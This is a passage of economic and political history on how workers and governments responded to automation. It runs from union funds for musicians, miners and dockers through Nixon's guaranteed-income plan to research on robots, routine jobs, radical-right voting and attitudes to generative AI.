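The Music Performance Trust Fund's income rose and fell with record sales. It received more than $20 million a year in the early 1980s and helped stage 55,000 free performances. After digital music cut into sales, its yearly income fell to $3.4 million, according to The New York Sun's *Concert Fund Dries Up*. The fund still exists and pledged $150,000 for music scholarships in 2026.

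### The coal miners' welfare fund

In 1945 the United Mine Workers asked mine owners to pay 10 cents into a medical fund for every ton of coal, and the owners refused. The miners went on strike on April 1, 1946, as The West Virginia Encyclopedia recounts. Coal heated homes and fuelled railroads and steel mills, so the government could not let the strike go on for long. President Harry Truman seized the mines, and his interior secretary negotiated a contract directly with the union's president, John L. Lewis. The contract required a payment of 5 cents a ton into a welfare and retirement fund.

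The rate rose to 10 cents in 1947, 20 in 1948, 30 in 1950 and 40 in 1952, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1973). After 20 years' work, a miner could retire at 60 on a pension of $100 a month. The fund also paid for medical care for miners and their families.

Basing the payment on tons produced protected the fund's income as machines replaced miners, whereas a tax on wages would have raised less. At 40 cents a ton, a mine that produced a million tons a year owed $400,000 however many people it employed. That came to $500 per miner at a mine with 800 miners and $1,333 at one with 300.

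Lewis wanted mechanisation anyway. Coal was losing customers to oil, and he thought only more productive mines could pay high wages. In 1950 the union reached an understanding with the large mining companies that it would not resist machines and would receive a share of the proceeds. David (2024), in *Mechanization Agreement*, describes the intended result as fewer miners working for higher wages. A machine introduced in 1948 could cut and load coal in one continuous operation, and surface mining needed even fewer people.

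The fund greatly helped those it covered. Its doctors searched Appalachia for injured miners, some of whom had spent years in bed, and sent them by train and plane to the country's best rehabilitation centres. Of 1,113 bedridden miners, 1,041 became able to walk or use a wheelchair, according to Southern Exposure's *The Rise and Fall of the UMW Fund*. In 1955 and 1956 the fund opened ten hospitals in areas that had few good ones.

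The number of working union miners fell from 400,000 in 1945 to 200,000 in 1955 and about 90,000 in the early 1960s, partly because of mechanisation and partly because of competition from oil and gas. In 1960 the fund cut off medical coverage for miners who had been out of work for more than a year, so those who most needed a share of the gains from mechanisation were the first to lose it. On a single day, 35,000 of these miners lost their health cards.

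The fund cut pensions to $75 a month in 1961 and soon sold its hospitals. It covered each year's spending from that year's coal payments, and nobody had a guaranteed right to benefits, so the trustees could reduce them whenever money ran short. By 1961, coal output had fallen by more than a third from its 1947 peak. The payment rate also stayed at 40 cents a ton until 1971, by which time inflation had reduced its value by about a third. Linking payments to output protects a fund when jobs are lost, but not when the market shrinks or prices rise.

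The union's next leaders made matters worse by keeping millions of dollars of the fund's money in a bank the union controlled, where it earned no interest, until a court ordered changes in 1971. Owners of small mines complained that the union and the large companies had conspired to drive them out of business. According to VanHofwegen's *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, one company alleged that the union had agreed to help finance mechanisation as part of the scheme.

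Miners won a promise of lifetime health coverage in 1974. But companies kept closing or leaving the union agreement, and those that remained had to pay for the others' retired miners. As costs rose, more companies left. By 1990 the health plans had a deficit of about $110 million (O'Connor 1998, *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel*). To keep the privately negotiated coverage going, Congress passed a law in 1992 that made companies pay for their former miners, including some companies that had left the industry. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress could not make Eastern Enterprises pay for miners the company had employed decades earlier.

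### The dockers' agreement of 1960

West Coast dockers still moved most cargo by hand in the 1950s, and their union had built up rules that preserved jobs. Some limited how much a crane could lift at once. Others set a minimum number of workers or required dockers to handle the same goods twice. In some ports half of a gang rested while the other half worked. These rules gave the union bargaining power, because employers could not take full advantage of new equipment while the rules remained.

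The employers bought them out in October 1960. They agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, and to add $1.5 million they had already set aside:

$5 million × 5.5 + $1.5 million = $29 million

In return, employers could use labour-saving machines, build larger loads and hire only the workers they needed. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) also required dockers to keep working during most disputes. For each day of an unauthorised stoppage, employers could withhold up to $13,650, roughly one day's share of their annual payment.

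Part of the money guaranteed dockers a minimum weekly income if the new methods, rather than a general fall in trade, left them short of work. Another part paid for early retirement and death benefits. A docker with 25 years' service could receive $7,920 on top of his pension when he retired at 65, or take it as $220 a month from age 62.

Only "fully registered" men, the most senior group, qualified for the fund. Ports also used partly registered men, who got whatever jobs the senior men left, and casual workers, who were hired after both. The two excluded groups were the most likely to lose work to machines.

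The dockers had made their bargain early, while most cargo still travelled loose. Container shipping had begun on the West Coast only in 1958. Trade grew quickly after the bargain, partly because of the Vietnam War, and the employers never had to pay the income guarantee during the first agreement. When that agreement ended in 1966, the union and the employers divided about $13 million of unused guarantee money among the senior men.

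Soon afterwards, containers seriously threatened dockers' jobs because factories and inland warehouses could pack them before they reached the docks. In July 1971 about 15,000 dockers began a strike that closed West Coast ports for a total of 134 days. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* for the dockers, the settlement guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week to senior men and 18 hours to partly registered men, but capped the employers' liability at $5.2 million a year. The dockers also won a tax of $1 a ton on some containers that other workers packed near the ports, but a federal judge struck it down within months.

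The union has renewed the basic exchange several times. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*, employers won the right to introduce new information technology in 2002 and automated equipment in 2008 in return for higher pay, better pensions and job guarantees. The association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* now lists guaranteed pay for up to 40 hours a week. The dockers' bargain has probably lasted better than the miners' because ships bound for the West Coast have few other places to unload, whereas power stations could switch from union coal to non-union coal or oil.

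### Who could stop production

Musicians, miners and dockers could each still halt the businesses that were replacing them. Record companies needed musicians to make the records that put other musicians out of work, mechanised mines needed miners to run the machines, and mechanised ports needed dockers. England's handloom weavers lacked this power because factories with power looms could operate without them.

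Workers lose the power to stop production if a technology can replace them entirely. That gave the dockers good reason to settle before containers spread. Relying on this power also limited who benefited, because a union has little reason to use its members' bargaining power for people who have already lost their jobs. The musicians' fund tried to help such people and provoked a revolt. The miners' fund dropped unemployed members when its income fell, and the dockers excluded casual workers from the start.

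Customers probably paid some of the cost through higher prices for records, coal and shipping. Petrillo told a reporter in 1944 that "it's always the public who pays".

### The General Motors contract

In 1950 the United Auto Workers signed a contract with General Motors that shared the gains from technology by giving every worker a yearly raise, called an "annual improvement factor". The contract did this without setting up a fund or waiting for workers to lose their jobs. The union and the company had tried the idea in a 1948 contract, which Time reported gave a raise of 3 cents an hour and adjusted pay for prices every quarter. The new contract lasted five years, increased the raise to 4 cents and added a pension of up to $125 a month, including Social Security.

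The yearly change in hourly pay was

4 cents + 1 cent for every 1.14-point rise in the consumer price index

If the index rose by 5.7 points in a year, pay rose by 9 cents, of which 5 cents made up for higher prices. The union's president, Walter Reuther, quoted the contract's reasoning that a better standard of living "depends upon technological progress" and on cooperation in achieving it. Reuther (1951), in *Report to the Membership*, estimated that if the whole workforce had similar contracts, Americans would gain $162 billion in five years.

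The formula's four-cent raise was a little over 2% of the average car worker's hourly pay, close to the productivity growth both sides expected in the economy as a whole. The raise did not depend on General Motors' own productivity, so if that grew faster, the company could keep the difference. A fixed number of cents also becomes a smaller percentage as wages rise. Later contracts corrected this by making the raise 6 cents or 2.5%, whichever was higher, as the Detroit Free Press reported.

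Delegates at a union conference worried about committing themselves for five years, according to Widick (1950). Emil Mazey, the union's secretary-treasurer, told a meeting of Reuther's supporters that members would be safe in either inflation or a depression. He was right about inflation. Prices rose quickly after the Korean War began in June 1950, and by 1952 price adjustments had added 26 cents an hour to wages, according to Time's *Wages & Salaries*.

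In exchange, the union stopped trying to influence the company's production and investment decisions, as *General Motors-United Auto Workers Landmark Contracts* explains. So the company could automate as it liked. The raise also applied only to hours worked, so laid-off workers got nothing from it. Bunk's *Detroit Autoworkers’ Elusive Postwar Boom* disputes the belief that the 1950 contracts made car workers prosperous, and points out that Chrysler's contract came only after a 104-day strike.

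Moberg, in *Treaty of Detroit Repealed*, writes that the contract set a standard for other unions and that many non-union employers felt pressure to come close to it. This influence is consistent with the fall in American inequality that Farber and his colleagues attribute partly to unions. But the raise was a term of a private contract, so it could last only as long as the union was strong enough to renew it.

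### The automation alarm in Washington

Unemployment was 2.9% in 1953. It did not return to its earlier level after either of the next two recessions, and in 1961 it averaged 6.7%. Many people blamed automation because factories were installing automatic machine tools and offices were buying their first computers. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy said that a major challenge of the decade was to keep people employed while machines replaced them.

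Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers disagreed with many labour experts about the cause of unemployment. The experts argued that automation was removing unskilled jobs and that the people who lost them lacked the skills for new ones, in which case the remedy was training. The Council argued that people and businesses were spending too little, so a tax cut would create jobs that workers could fill with little retraining.

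Congress tried training first. The Manpower Development and Training Act of March 1962 paid for courses and living allowances for trainees. Its supporters had experienced workers in mind, such as machinists whose skills had become obsolete. As unemployment fell and these workers found jobs, officials directed more of the money to young people and the long-term poor. About two million people had enrolled by 1973, when Congress replaced the programme. The programme helped people compete for jobs but gave them no claim on the income from automation.

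In March 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Lyndon Johnson a much more radical proposal. The committee's roughly thirty academics, writers and activists included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. They named three revolutions, in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", their term for combining computers with self-regulating machines. Most of their memorandum was about cybernation.

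They argued that such machines could produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. Most people received their income through a job, so a country could have plenty of goods while many people lacked the money to buy them. Their main remedy was to give every individual and family an adequate income "as a matter of right". Until then, they wanted the government to create jobs through large programmes of education, housing and public transport.

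Johnson's staff replied politely and did nothing about the income proposal. He had already announced his War on Poverty, which relied mainly on education, training and local programmes. The memorandum also specified no payment, tax rate or bill that Congress could vote on, so in Kingdon's terms it identified a problem but offered no workable policy.

### The automation commission and the return of full employment

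In August 1964 Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to find out who was right. Its 14 members included Reuther; IBM's head, Thomas Watson Jr.; and the economist Robert Solow. By the time they reported in February 1966, unemployment was 3.8%.

In February 1964 Johnson signed the large tax cut that Kennedy's economists had wanted, and spending on the Vietnam War rose sharply from 1965. If automation had made millions of people unemployable, the extra spending should have caused shortages of skilled workers long before unemployment fell as low as it did. Instead, employers hired and trained many of the people the pessimists had expected them to reject. The draft also took young men out of the labour market, so the fall in unemployment slightly overstates how well the economy absorbed workers.

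The commissioners found that productivity growth had risen from about 2% a year before the end of the Second World War to about 3% afterward. They concluded that this increase was too small to explain the unemployment of the late 1950s, which they blamed mainly on weak demand. They wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", but agreed that it could still ruin particular workers, towns and trades.

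They largely rejected the alarm but still recommended much of what the people raising it had asked for. They wanted the government to employ 500,000 people in hospitals, schools and other public services, and to provide two years of free education after high school. They also asked Congress to study a "minimum income allowance" or "negative income tax". Under a negative income tax, households below a certain income receive money from the tax authorities instead of paying it.

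Congress did little about either the jobs or the allowance. Employers were short of workers, so few voters feared that machines would leave them without an income. Concern about automation had lasted long enough for Congress to pass a training law and create a commission, but it faded before the commission's work could lead to a concrete income policy.

### Nixon's Family Assistance Plan

The guaranteed income got furthest in Congress after alarm about automation had ended. By then, its supporters had found other reasons for it. The conservative economist Milton Friedman had proposed a negative income tax in 1962 as a simpler replacement for existing welfare programmes, and more than 1,200 economists endorsed some form of guaranteed income in 1968. The main welfare programme, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, mostly served single mothers and usually gave nothing to couples who lived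 together and worked for low pay. The number of people on it more than doubled in the 1960s. Riots in cities had also made poverty a more urgent issue.

President Richard Nixon proposed the Family Assistance Plan in August 1969, when unemployment was about 3.5%. It was a guaranteed income for families with children, whether or not the parents worked. A family would get $500 a year for each of its first two members and $300 for each additional one. It could earn $720 without losing anything, and above that the payment fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned. For a family of *n* people earning more than $720,

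payment = $1,000 + $300 × (*n* − 2) − 0.5 × (earnings − $720)

until it reached zero. Take a couple with two children who earned $2,000. Their basic payment was $1,600, and they lost half of the $1,280 they earned above the threshold, or $640. They would therefore have received $960 and had $2,960 in total.

| Annual earnings, family of four | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
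| $720 | $1,600 | $2,320 |
| $2,000 | $960 | $2,960 |
| $3,000 | $460 | $3,460 |
| $3,920 | $0 | $3,920 |

The official poverty line for a family of four was about $3,700 in 1969. The plan alone would have left a family without earnings far below that, although most such families could also get food stamps. Adults who could work, except mothers of young children, would have had to register for a job or training or lose their part of the payment. Single people and childless couples would have received nothing. The guarantee was narrower than the one the Triple Revolution group had wanted.

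### Defeat in the Senate

The House passed the plan in April 1970 by 243 votes to 155. It then went to the Senate Finance Committee, where conservatives from both parties opposed it.

John Williams, a Republican from Delaware, focused on how the payment would interact with other benefits. For each extra dollar a family earned, the plan would reduce its payment by 50 cents. The family could also pay more rent in public housing, receive fewer food stamps and owe payroll tax. If its income passed the limit for Medicaid, the public health programme for the poor, it could lose its medical coverage all at once and end up worse off for having earned more. The existing system had similar traps, but Nixon had promised that his plan would reward work, so the examples seriously damaged it.

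Southern conservatives had another reason to object. The $1,600 payment was well above what Mississippi gave welfare families, and it would have helped many Black farm labourers and domestic workers turn down very low wages. These were largely the occupations Congress had excluded from Social Security in 1935.

On the left, the National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented people on welfare, demanded $5,500 a year for a family of four. Many northern states already paid more than the $1,600 in Nixon's plan, so their welfare families stood to gain little from it and would face its work rules. Some liberal senators agreed that the payment was too low.

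In November 1970 conservatives and liberals on the committee combined to reject the plan by 10 votes to 6. Three changed votes would have reversed the result, though the plan might still have failed in the full Senate. The House passed a revised version in June 1971 that replaced both the $1,600 and food stamps with $2,400 for a family of four. A year later Nixon refused to compromise with liberal senators who wanted a somewhat higher payment, and his version could not pass the Senate without their support. During the 1972 election campaign he attacked his Democratic opponent, George McGovern, for proposing to give every American $1,000 a year.

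That October, Congress dropped the plan for families but kept a less controversial part of the same bill, Supplemental Security Income. This program set a national minimum income for poor people who were over 65, blind or disabled. Payments began in 1974 and continue today. The program covers people whom Congress did not expect to work, so a healthy 40-year-old who loses a job to automation does not qualify.

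## Computers and industrial robots since 1980

American unemployment fell in the 1960s before Congress could act on fears of automation. From about 1980, computers and industrial robots replaced much routine work, and many workers' pay fell behind, but rich democracies created few new institutions to share the gains. In western Europe, people more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right. In the United States, areas exposed to robots swung towards Donald Trump, who promised tariffs and less immigration.

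### How automating routine tasks shifts income

A task is routine if it follows rules explicit enough to program. Adding up invoices and welding the same joint all day are both routine. Routine work isn't always low-skilled. In the index that Thewissen and Rueda (2019) use, office clerks do the most routine work of any occupation, while drivers, who must keep adjusting to their surroundings, do some of the least.

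Most routine jobs paid middling wages. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) reviews research on the Americans who lost such jobs. Many moved into low-paid services such as cleaning and personal care, and others stopped working. Men with little education did worst, and women with degrees gained most.

Suppose an employer pays a clerk $20 an hour and can buy software that does the same work for $18. The employer saves $2 an hour. If the clerk's next-best job pays $13, the clerk loses $7 an hour. The software company spends part of the $18 on programmers' wages and keeps the rest as profit. If less than $5 of the $18 is profit, the clerk loses more than the two companies gain.

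Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, estimate that automation accounts for 50–70% of the change over four decades in American pay differences between groups of workers, such as young men without degrees and older women with them. The figure does not cover inequality within each group or measure how much average pay fell. In 2024 they estimated that automation accounted for 52% of the growth in inequality between groups, and attributed about a fifth of that to employers automating jobs that paid more than the workers could earn elsewhere.

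Their main measure of automation is based partly on the fall in each industry's labour share, which weaker unions or less competition between firms could also cause. They found a similar pattern using data on robots, software and specialised machinery instead. But automation, weaker unions and reduced competition affected many of the same workers at the same time, so the exact share due to automation remains uncertain.

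### How many jobs did robots replace?

For robots alone, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared American commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If about 60% of adults have jobs, a thousand workers come from a population of about 1,670 adults, so the effect is

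0.002 × 1,670 ≈ 3.3 jobs per robot

MIT Sloan puts the total at about 400,000 jobs. The 2017 working paper gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for employment and 0.25% to 0.5% for wages, so the published figures are towards the lower end for employment and the higher end for wages.

Car makers use a large share of America's robots, so other troubles in the car industry could be mistaken for effects of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the most exposed areas had not been declining faster than others before 1990, and that the effect of robots was distinct from that of Chinese imports. A harder problem is that comparing areas shows only how exposed areas did relative to others. To estimate a national total, they had to assume how much workers elsewhere gained from cheaper goods.

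The effect of robots on employment also differs between countries. German factories use more robots per worker than American ones, but Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs in Germany offset the factory jobs lost, according to *Effect of Industrial Robots on Employment in China*.

Robots were also a small part of automation. The United States had about 1.7 robots per thousand workers in 2015. If each additional robot per thousand workers lowered average wages by 0.42%, all of them together would have lowered wages by about 0.7%, so software and other machinery must account for most of automation's effect on pay.

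### What governments did create

Vickers and Ziebarth conclude that the United States "failed through inaction" in responding to computers. But transfers grew in many countries. Public social spending in the rich democracies rose from roughly 15% of national income in 1980 to about 20% in 2019, although much of the increase paid for pensions and health care as populations aged.

Some governments also did more to raise low incomes. France introduced a guaranteed minimum income in 1988, Britain a national minimum wage in 1999 and Germany one in 2015. The United States repeatedly expanded a tax credit that tops up low wages. These measures surely helped many people who had lost routine jobs, but their purpose was to reduce poverty and low pay, and none gave workers a claim on the profits from automation.

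Two of the boldest measures did not last. Italy introduced a means-tested "citizens' income" in 2019, and a new government replaced it with a narrower benefit in 2024. In 2021 the US Congress raised the child tax credit to as much as $3,600 a year per child and paid it to nearly all poor families, then let the increase expire after a year. The pandemic opened the political window for the US increase, which had little to do with computers.

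### Slow losses and weak unions

The losses may have come too slowly to prompt reform. In Thewissen and Rueda's data on 11 western European countries, routine occupations' share of employment fell by 4.3 percentage points between 2002 and 2012. That is less than half a point a year, slow enough for employers to manage much of the decline by not replacing people who retired. England's handloom weavers, by contrast, lost most of their income within two decades.

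American losses came more suddenly. Frey and colleagues note that after the recession of 2008–09, high-paid and low-paid jobs recovered but routine ones did not. People who lost work in a financial crisis had good reason to blame the banks, and the role of technology became clear only when the jobs failed to return.

The losses were also concentrated in places such as Michigan, which may have limited national demand for reform. But Michigan is a swing state, so presidential candidates had strong reason to offer its workers something. They mostly offered protection from imports.

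Unions might have responded to these losses by demanding a share of the gains, as they had in the postwar bargains. But union membership fell from 20% of American employees in 1983 to 10% in 2023. Piero Stanig, who studies the politics of automation, told PsyPost he suspected that union decline partly explained why the reaction to economic distress was right-wing.

Thewissen and Rueda's survey offers some support for this, since union members' support for redistribution was 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale than that of otherwise similar people. However, people who already favour redistribution may be more likely to join a union. Sweden is a stronger objection, because strong unions were evidently not enough to protect redistributive policies there. About two-thirds of Swedish employees still belong to unions, yet the country abolished its wage-earner funds in the early 1990s, its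 inheritance tax in 2004 and its wealth tax in 2007.

### Taxes that favour equipment

American tax law encouraged employers to automate. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in 2020 that taxes took at least a quarter of the return to labour in the 2010s, but only about 10% of the return on equipment and software. They put the rate on equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. A firm could therefore profit from replacing a worker with a machine even if the machine was no cheaper than the worker before tax.

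This helps explain why firms automated so much, and it reduced the revenue available to share, but it doesn't explain why voters failed to demand something different. The history of these tax breaks does show that political windows opened for groups with goals other than redistribution. In 2002, after one recession, and again in 2008, during another, Congress let firms immediately deduct more of the cost of new equipment. Business groups had a proposal ready that politicians could present as a way to create jobs. In 2025 Congress made the full immediate deduction permanent.

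### Disability insurance as a substitute

Existing programmes offset some of the damage, so governments faced less pressure to create new ones. The main American example is Social Security Disability Insurance, which supported about 2.9 million disabled workers in 1980 and 9 million at its peak in 2014.

The programme pays people whose health prevents them from doing substantial work for at least a year. For older applicants, officials also consider education and past jobs. For example, a 55-year-old machine operator with a damaged back and little schooling may keep working in some pain while his factory is open. If it closes, officials may decide that he can't adapt to another kind of job and award him a benefit. They would probably expect a 35-year-old graduate with the same injury to find a desk job.

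Low-paid workers also had a growing financial reason to apply. The benefit formula is indexed to average wages, so as their own wages fell behind the average, benefits replaced a larger share of their pay.

Automation does not account for the whole increase, because the population also aged, more women had worked long enough to qualify, and Congress eased the medical rules in 1984. The number of recipients has fallen since 2014, to a little over 7 million.

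Disability insurance may have weakened demand for reform because it treats each person's loss as a medical matter. Thousands of people who lose work to the same machines apply separately, and each has to prove that they can't work. Those who win benefits have an income to protect, and claimants may worry that campaigning or looking for a job will lose them the claim. This is plausible, but most people who lost routine jobs never received the benefit, so it can't explain by itself why they didn't demand more.

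### Robots and the radical right in Europe

People harmed by automation did change how they voted. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Looking only at people's current jobs would have missed those whom robots had already pushed out of factories. The researchers therefore predicted which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread, given characteristics such as age and education. Their measure is

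exposure = (sum over occupations of [chance of holding the job × how easily robots can do it]) × pace of robot adoption

Suppose someone would have had a 60% chance of factory work, with an automation score of 0.8, and a 40% chance of office work, with a score of 0.3. The part in brackets is then 0.60. For someone with a 10% chance of factory work and a 90% chance of office work, it is 0.35. The gap in exposure between two such people is wider in a country where firms are installing robots quickly.

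People with higher exposure tended to support the radical right more. The result held after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalisation.

A lack of money did not obviously prevent a different response. Colantone told Bocconi University that import competition had ruined whole industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots succeed and produce resources that could finance redistribution.

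### The 2016 presidential election

Frey and colleagues asked whether robots had helped elect Trump. They estimated each commuting zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the national growth in robots in each industry between 2011 and 2015. They then compared this exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote from 2012 to 2016 across 3,108 counties.

In a simple comparison, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure swung to Trump by 1.3 points more than a county at the 25th percentile. Adjusting for education, race, manufacturing, Chinese imports and differences between states reduced the gap to about 0.4 points.

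They then used two instrumental variables. The first replaced each area's 2011 industry mix with its 1980 mix, which raised the fully adjusted gap to about 0.9 points. But places that made cars in 1980 had many other troubles by 2016, some of which could also have affected the vote. The second used robot adoption in ten European countries, but with all the adjustments, it predicted American robot exposure too poorly to give a useful estimate.

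According to the first instrument's estimate, Trump would have lost Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency, if the increase in exposure to robots had been 95% smaller. He would have lost Pennsylvania by a hundredth of a percentage point. The plain estimate with the same adjustments is less than half as large. Using it in the same calculation flips only Michigan, and Trump still wins with 290 of the 538 electoral votes. The study is reasonable evidence that robots moved some votes to Trump, but weak evidence that they decided the election.

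### Why trade and immigration took the blame

Trump barely mentioned technology in his 2016 campaign. Wu argues in *Misattributed blame* that people whose jobs are threatened by automation often blame globalisation, then demand policies that do little for them. American workers who lost jobs to imports had long been able to get extra income support and training through Trade Adjustment Assistance, but those who lost jobs to robots generally could not.

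Ignorance is only part of the explanation. In a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work, 35% said technology replacing jobs was one reason, slightly more than the 32% who mentioned jobs going overseas.

Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) suggest that politicians had their own reasons to focus on trade. Nationalist voters agree on opposing imports but are divided over machines, because domestic automation makes their country more self-sufficient even as it eliminates factory jobs. In the paper's model, tariffs also reduce support for unemployment insurance, because voters who expect a tariff to save their jobs see less need for insurance against losing them.

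Many Americans who wanted action on automation preferred to restrict it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past* reports that 85% of respondents in a 2017 survey wanted to limit robots to hazardous work. In September 2019 Bill de Blasio, a Democratic presidential candidate, proposed requiring companies to get a permit for automation that displaced workers. He left the race the same month. Another candidate, Andrew Yang, based his campaign on paying every adult $1,000 a month in response to automation, and dropped out after the second state voted.

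### Automation risk and support for redistribution

A person whose job may disappear has a reason to want better insurance. Thewissen and Rueda tested this with 64,639 responses from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012. People in more routine occupations agreed more strongly that governments should reduce income differences, even after adjustments for income, education and union membership.

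The effect was small. A one-standard-deviation increase in routine work, roughly the difference between a building worker and a machine operator, was associated with a rise of 0.05 points on the five-point scale, from an average of 3.66. The effect was more than twice as large for someone earning 175% of the average income as for someone earning half the average, who had less to lose. Thewissen and Rueda see a possible alliance between poorly paid workers in jobs that are hard to automate and well-paid workers in routine ones.

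The pattern reversed within routine occupations. People with the most routine jobs wanted slightly less redistribution than others in this group, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers excluded office clerks. The main result may therefore partly reflect other differences between routine and non-routine occupations.

Political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments in the United States to test whether information about automation changes people's views. Her warnings corrected people's beliefs about how many jobs automation threatened, but the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) reports that the warnings did not increase support for policies to prepare workers. People also kept their views on immigration and trade after seeing evidence that automation was the bigger threat to jobs, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and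 fear* (2019).

Other researchers got different results. *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (Naked Capitalism, 2023) describes an experiment in which fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution, and made them more likely to plan to join a union. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that worried workers wanted to slow technology down but showed little extra demand for compensation.

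Averages may hide some of the effect. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings about automation and jobs. The information reduced people's concerns overall, but it moved their policy views in opposite directions depending on what they had believed before.

### Repeating the tests for generative AI

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) applied Zhang's earlier test to AI that could transform the economy. They told some of their 2,440 American participants that such AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The warnings made people more worried about unemployment, and a nearer date generally made no difference. The warnings did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

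Using a technology may affect political views more than reading a forecast about it. In a July 2023 experiment for *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 working-age people in Britain three office tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute at work. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The people encouraged to use it became no more afraid for their own jobs and thought better of AI, but they also became more supportive of generous social policies and placed themselves further to the left. The researchers suggest that this group expected to benefit but worried about other people. All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, so they may have been unusually comfortable with it.

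Seeing what AI can do may also affect which policies people want. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed workers videos of language models doing the main task of their own occupation. The workers became more favourable to automation taxes and AI regulation, but not to ordinary redistribution.

Battiston and his co-authors also tested what politicians could gain by raising the subject. In late 2024 they showed some of their 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy an invented political statement about AI and automation. Of those who saw no statement, 64% wanted politicians to act. A pessimistic statement raised demand for action by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Support for redistribution rose slightly after every version, including the optimistic one.

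But the statements did not mobilise people. The optimistic and balanced ones reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points, and only about 3% of all participants signed one. The results were similar in all three countries, despite their different institutions. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties have said so little about AI. However, few participants could have lost a job to AI by then, and a politician's speech does not come close to reproducing that experience.

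Generative AI may threaten graduates who were safe from earlier automation. Thewissen and Rueda's results suggest that graduates' higher incomes could make them want more insurance. But *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* links graduates' feeling vulnerable to technology with support for right-wing populist parties, much as other researchers found for factory workers.

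## What separates the cases that redistributed from those that did not

The table compares the cases. Each lag runs from the spread of the technology to the main laws or agreements, and most starting dates are approximate.

| Shock | Effect on incomes | Who could press a claim | What followed | Lag in years | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British textile machinery, 1780s | Weavers' pay collapsed; average pay rose slowly | Workers with few votes and weak unions | Factory Acts, 1833–47; union rights, 1871–75 | About 50–65; almost 90 | Yes |
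| English threshing machines, 1810s | Labourers lost winter pay | Rioters without votes | Reform Act, 1832; harsher poor relief, 1834 | About 20 | No redistribution to labourers |
| German heavy industry, 1850s | Wages rose, but illness or injury could end them | Socialist voters | Social insurance, 1883–89 | About 30 | Yes |
| American railroads, 1870s | Some farmers lost out to distant competitors | Farmers with votes and a party | Income tax, 1894 and 1913 | 24 and 43 | Only the 1913 tax |
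| Norwegian hydropower, 1900s | Waterfalls soared in value | Voters, against mostly foreign buyers | Licences and reversion, 1906–17 | 0–10 | Yes |
| Norwegian and Alaskan oil, 1970s | Very large rents | States that already owned the oil | Special taxes and public funds, 1975–90 | Up to 20 | Yes, though Alaska's dividend shrank |
| Swedish industry, postwar | The best firms kept extra profits | Strong unions and an allied party | Wage-earner funds, 1983 | No clear start | No |
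| American electrification, 1910s | Output grew faster than pay | Strikers and voters, after 1929 | New Deal, 1933–38 | About 14–19 | Mostly |
| American postwar automation, unionised trades | Musicians, miners and dockers lost work or expected to | Unions that could stop production | Payments from employers, 1943–60 | 0–15 | Partly |
| American postwar automation, other workers | Most of the feared losses did not come | No organised group | Congress rejected a guaranteed income, 1970–72 | None | Never enacted |
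| Computers and robots, since 1980 | Routine workers' pay fell behind | Scattered voters and weaker unions | Few new institutions | Over 40 so far | None to judge |

The severity of the losses does not explain which shocks led to redistribution. Handloom weavers suffered one of the worst falls in income and received almost nothing, while German factory workers gained insurance as their wages were rising. Even where reform succeeded, the people who benefited were often not the ones the technology had harmed.

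### War and taxes on the rich

The main rival explanation is war. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argued that the usual account of redistribution credits democracy and workers' parties but overlooks mass warfare. For *Taxing the Rich* (2015), they collected top income tax rates in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. Comparing each country with itself over time, they found that its top rate rose by about 17 percentage points after it mobilised for a mass war. The rise was about 15 points when they controlled for the country's previous rate instead. They found no evidence that giving all men the vote raised the top rate.

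In the version that accounts for previous rates, about 79% of any increase carries over from one five-year period to the next. The part of a war's effect that remains after *n* periods is therefore

14.9 × 0.79^*n* percentage points

After 20 years, about 6 points would remain. War could open a political window for high taxes, but something else had to keep them high.

The wartime tax increases fell mainly on the rich. In Britain, total taxes on an income of £10,000 rose from 8% in 1913 to 42.5% in 1918, while those on an income of £200 rose from 4% to 7.9%. Scheve and Stasavage attribute the difference to a new argument that if the state forced poor men to risk their lives, it was only fair to make the rich give up more of their money. In Canada, the finance minister still rejected an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax in July,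 after unions and the left had called for the "conscription of wealth".

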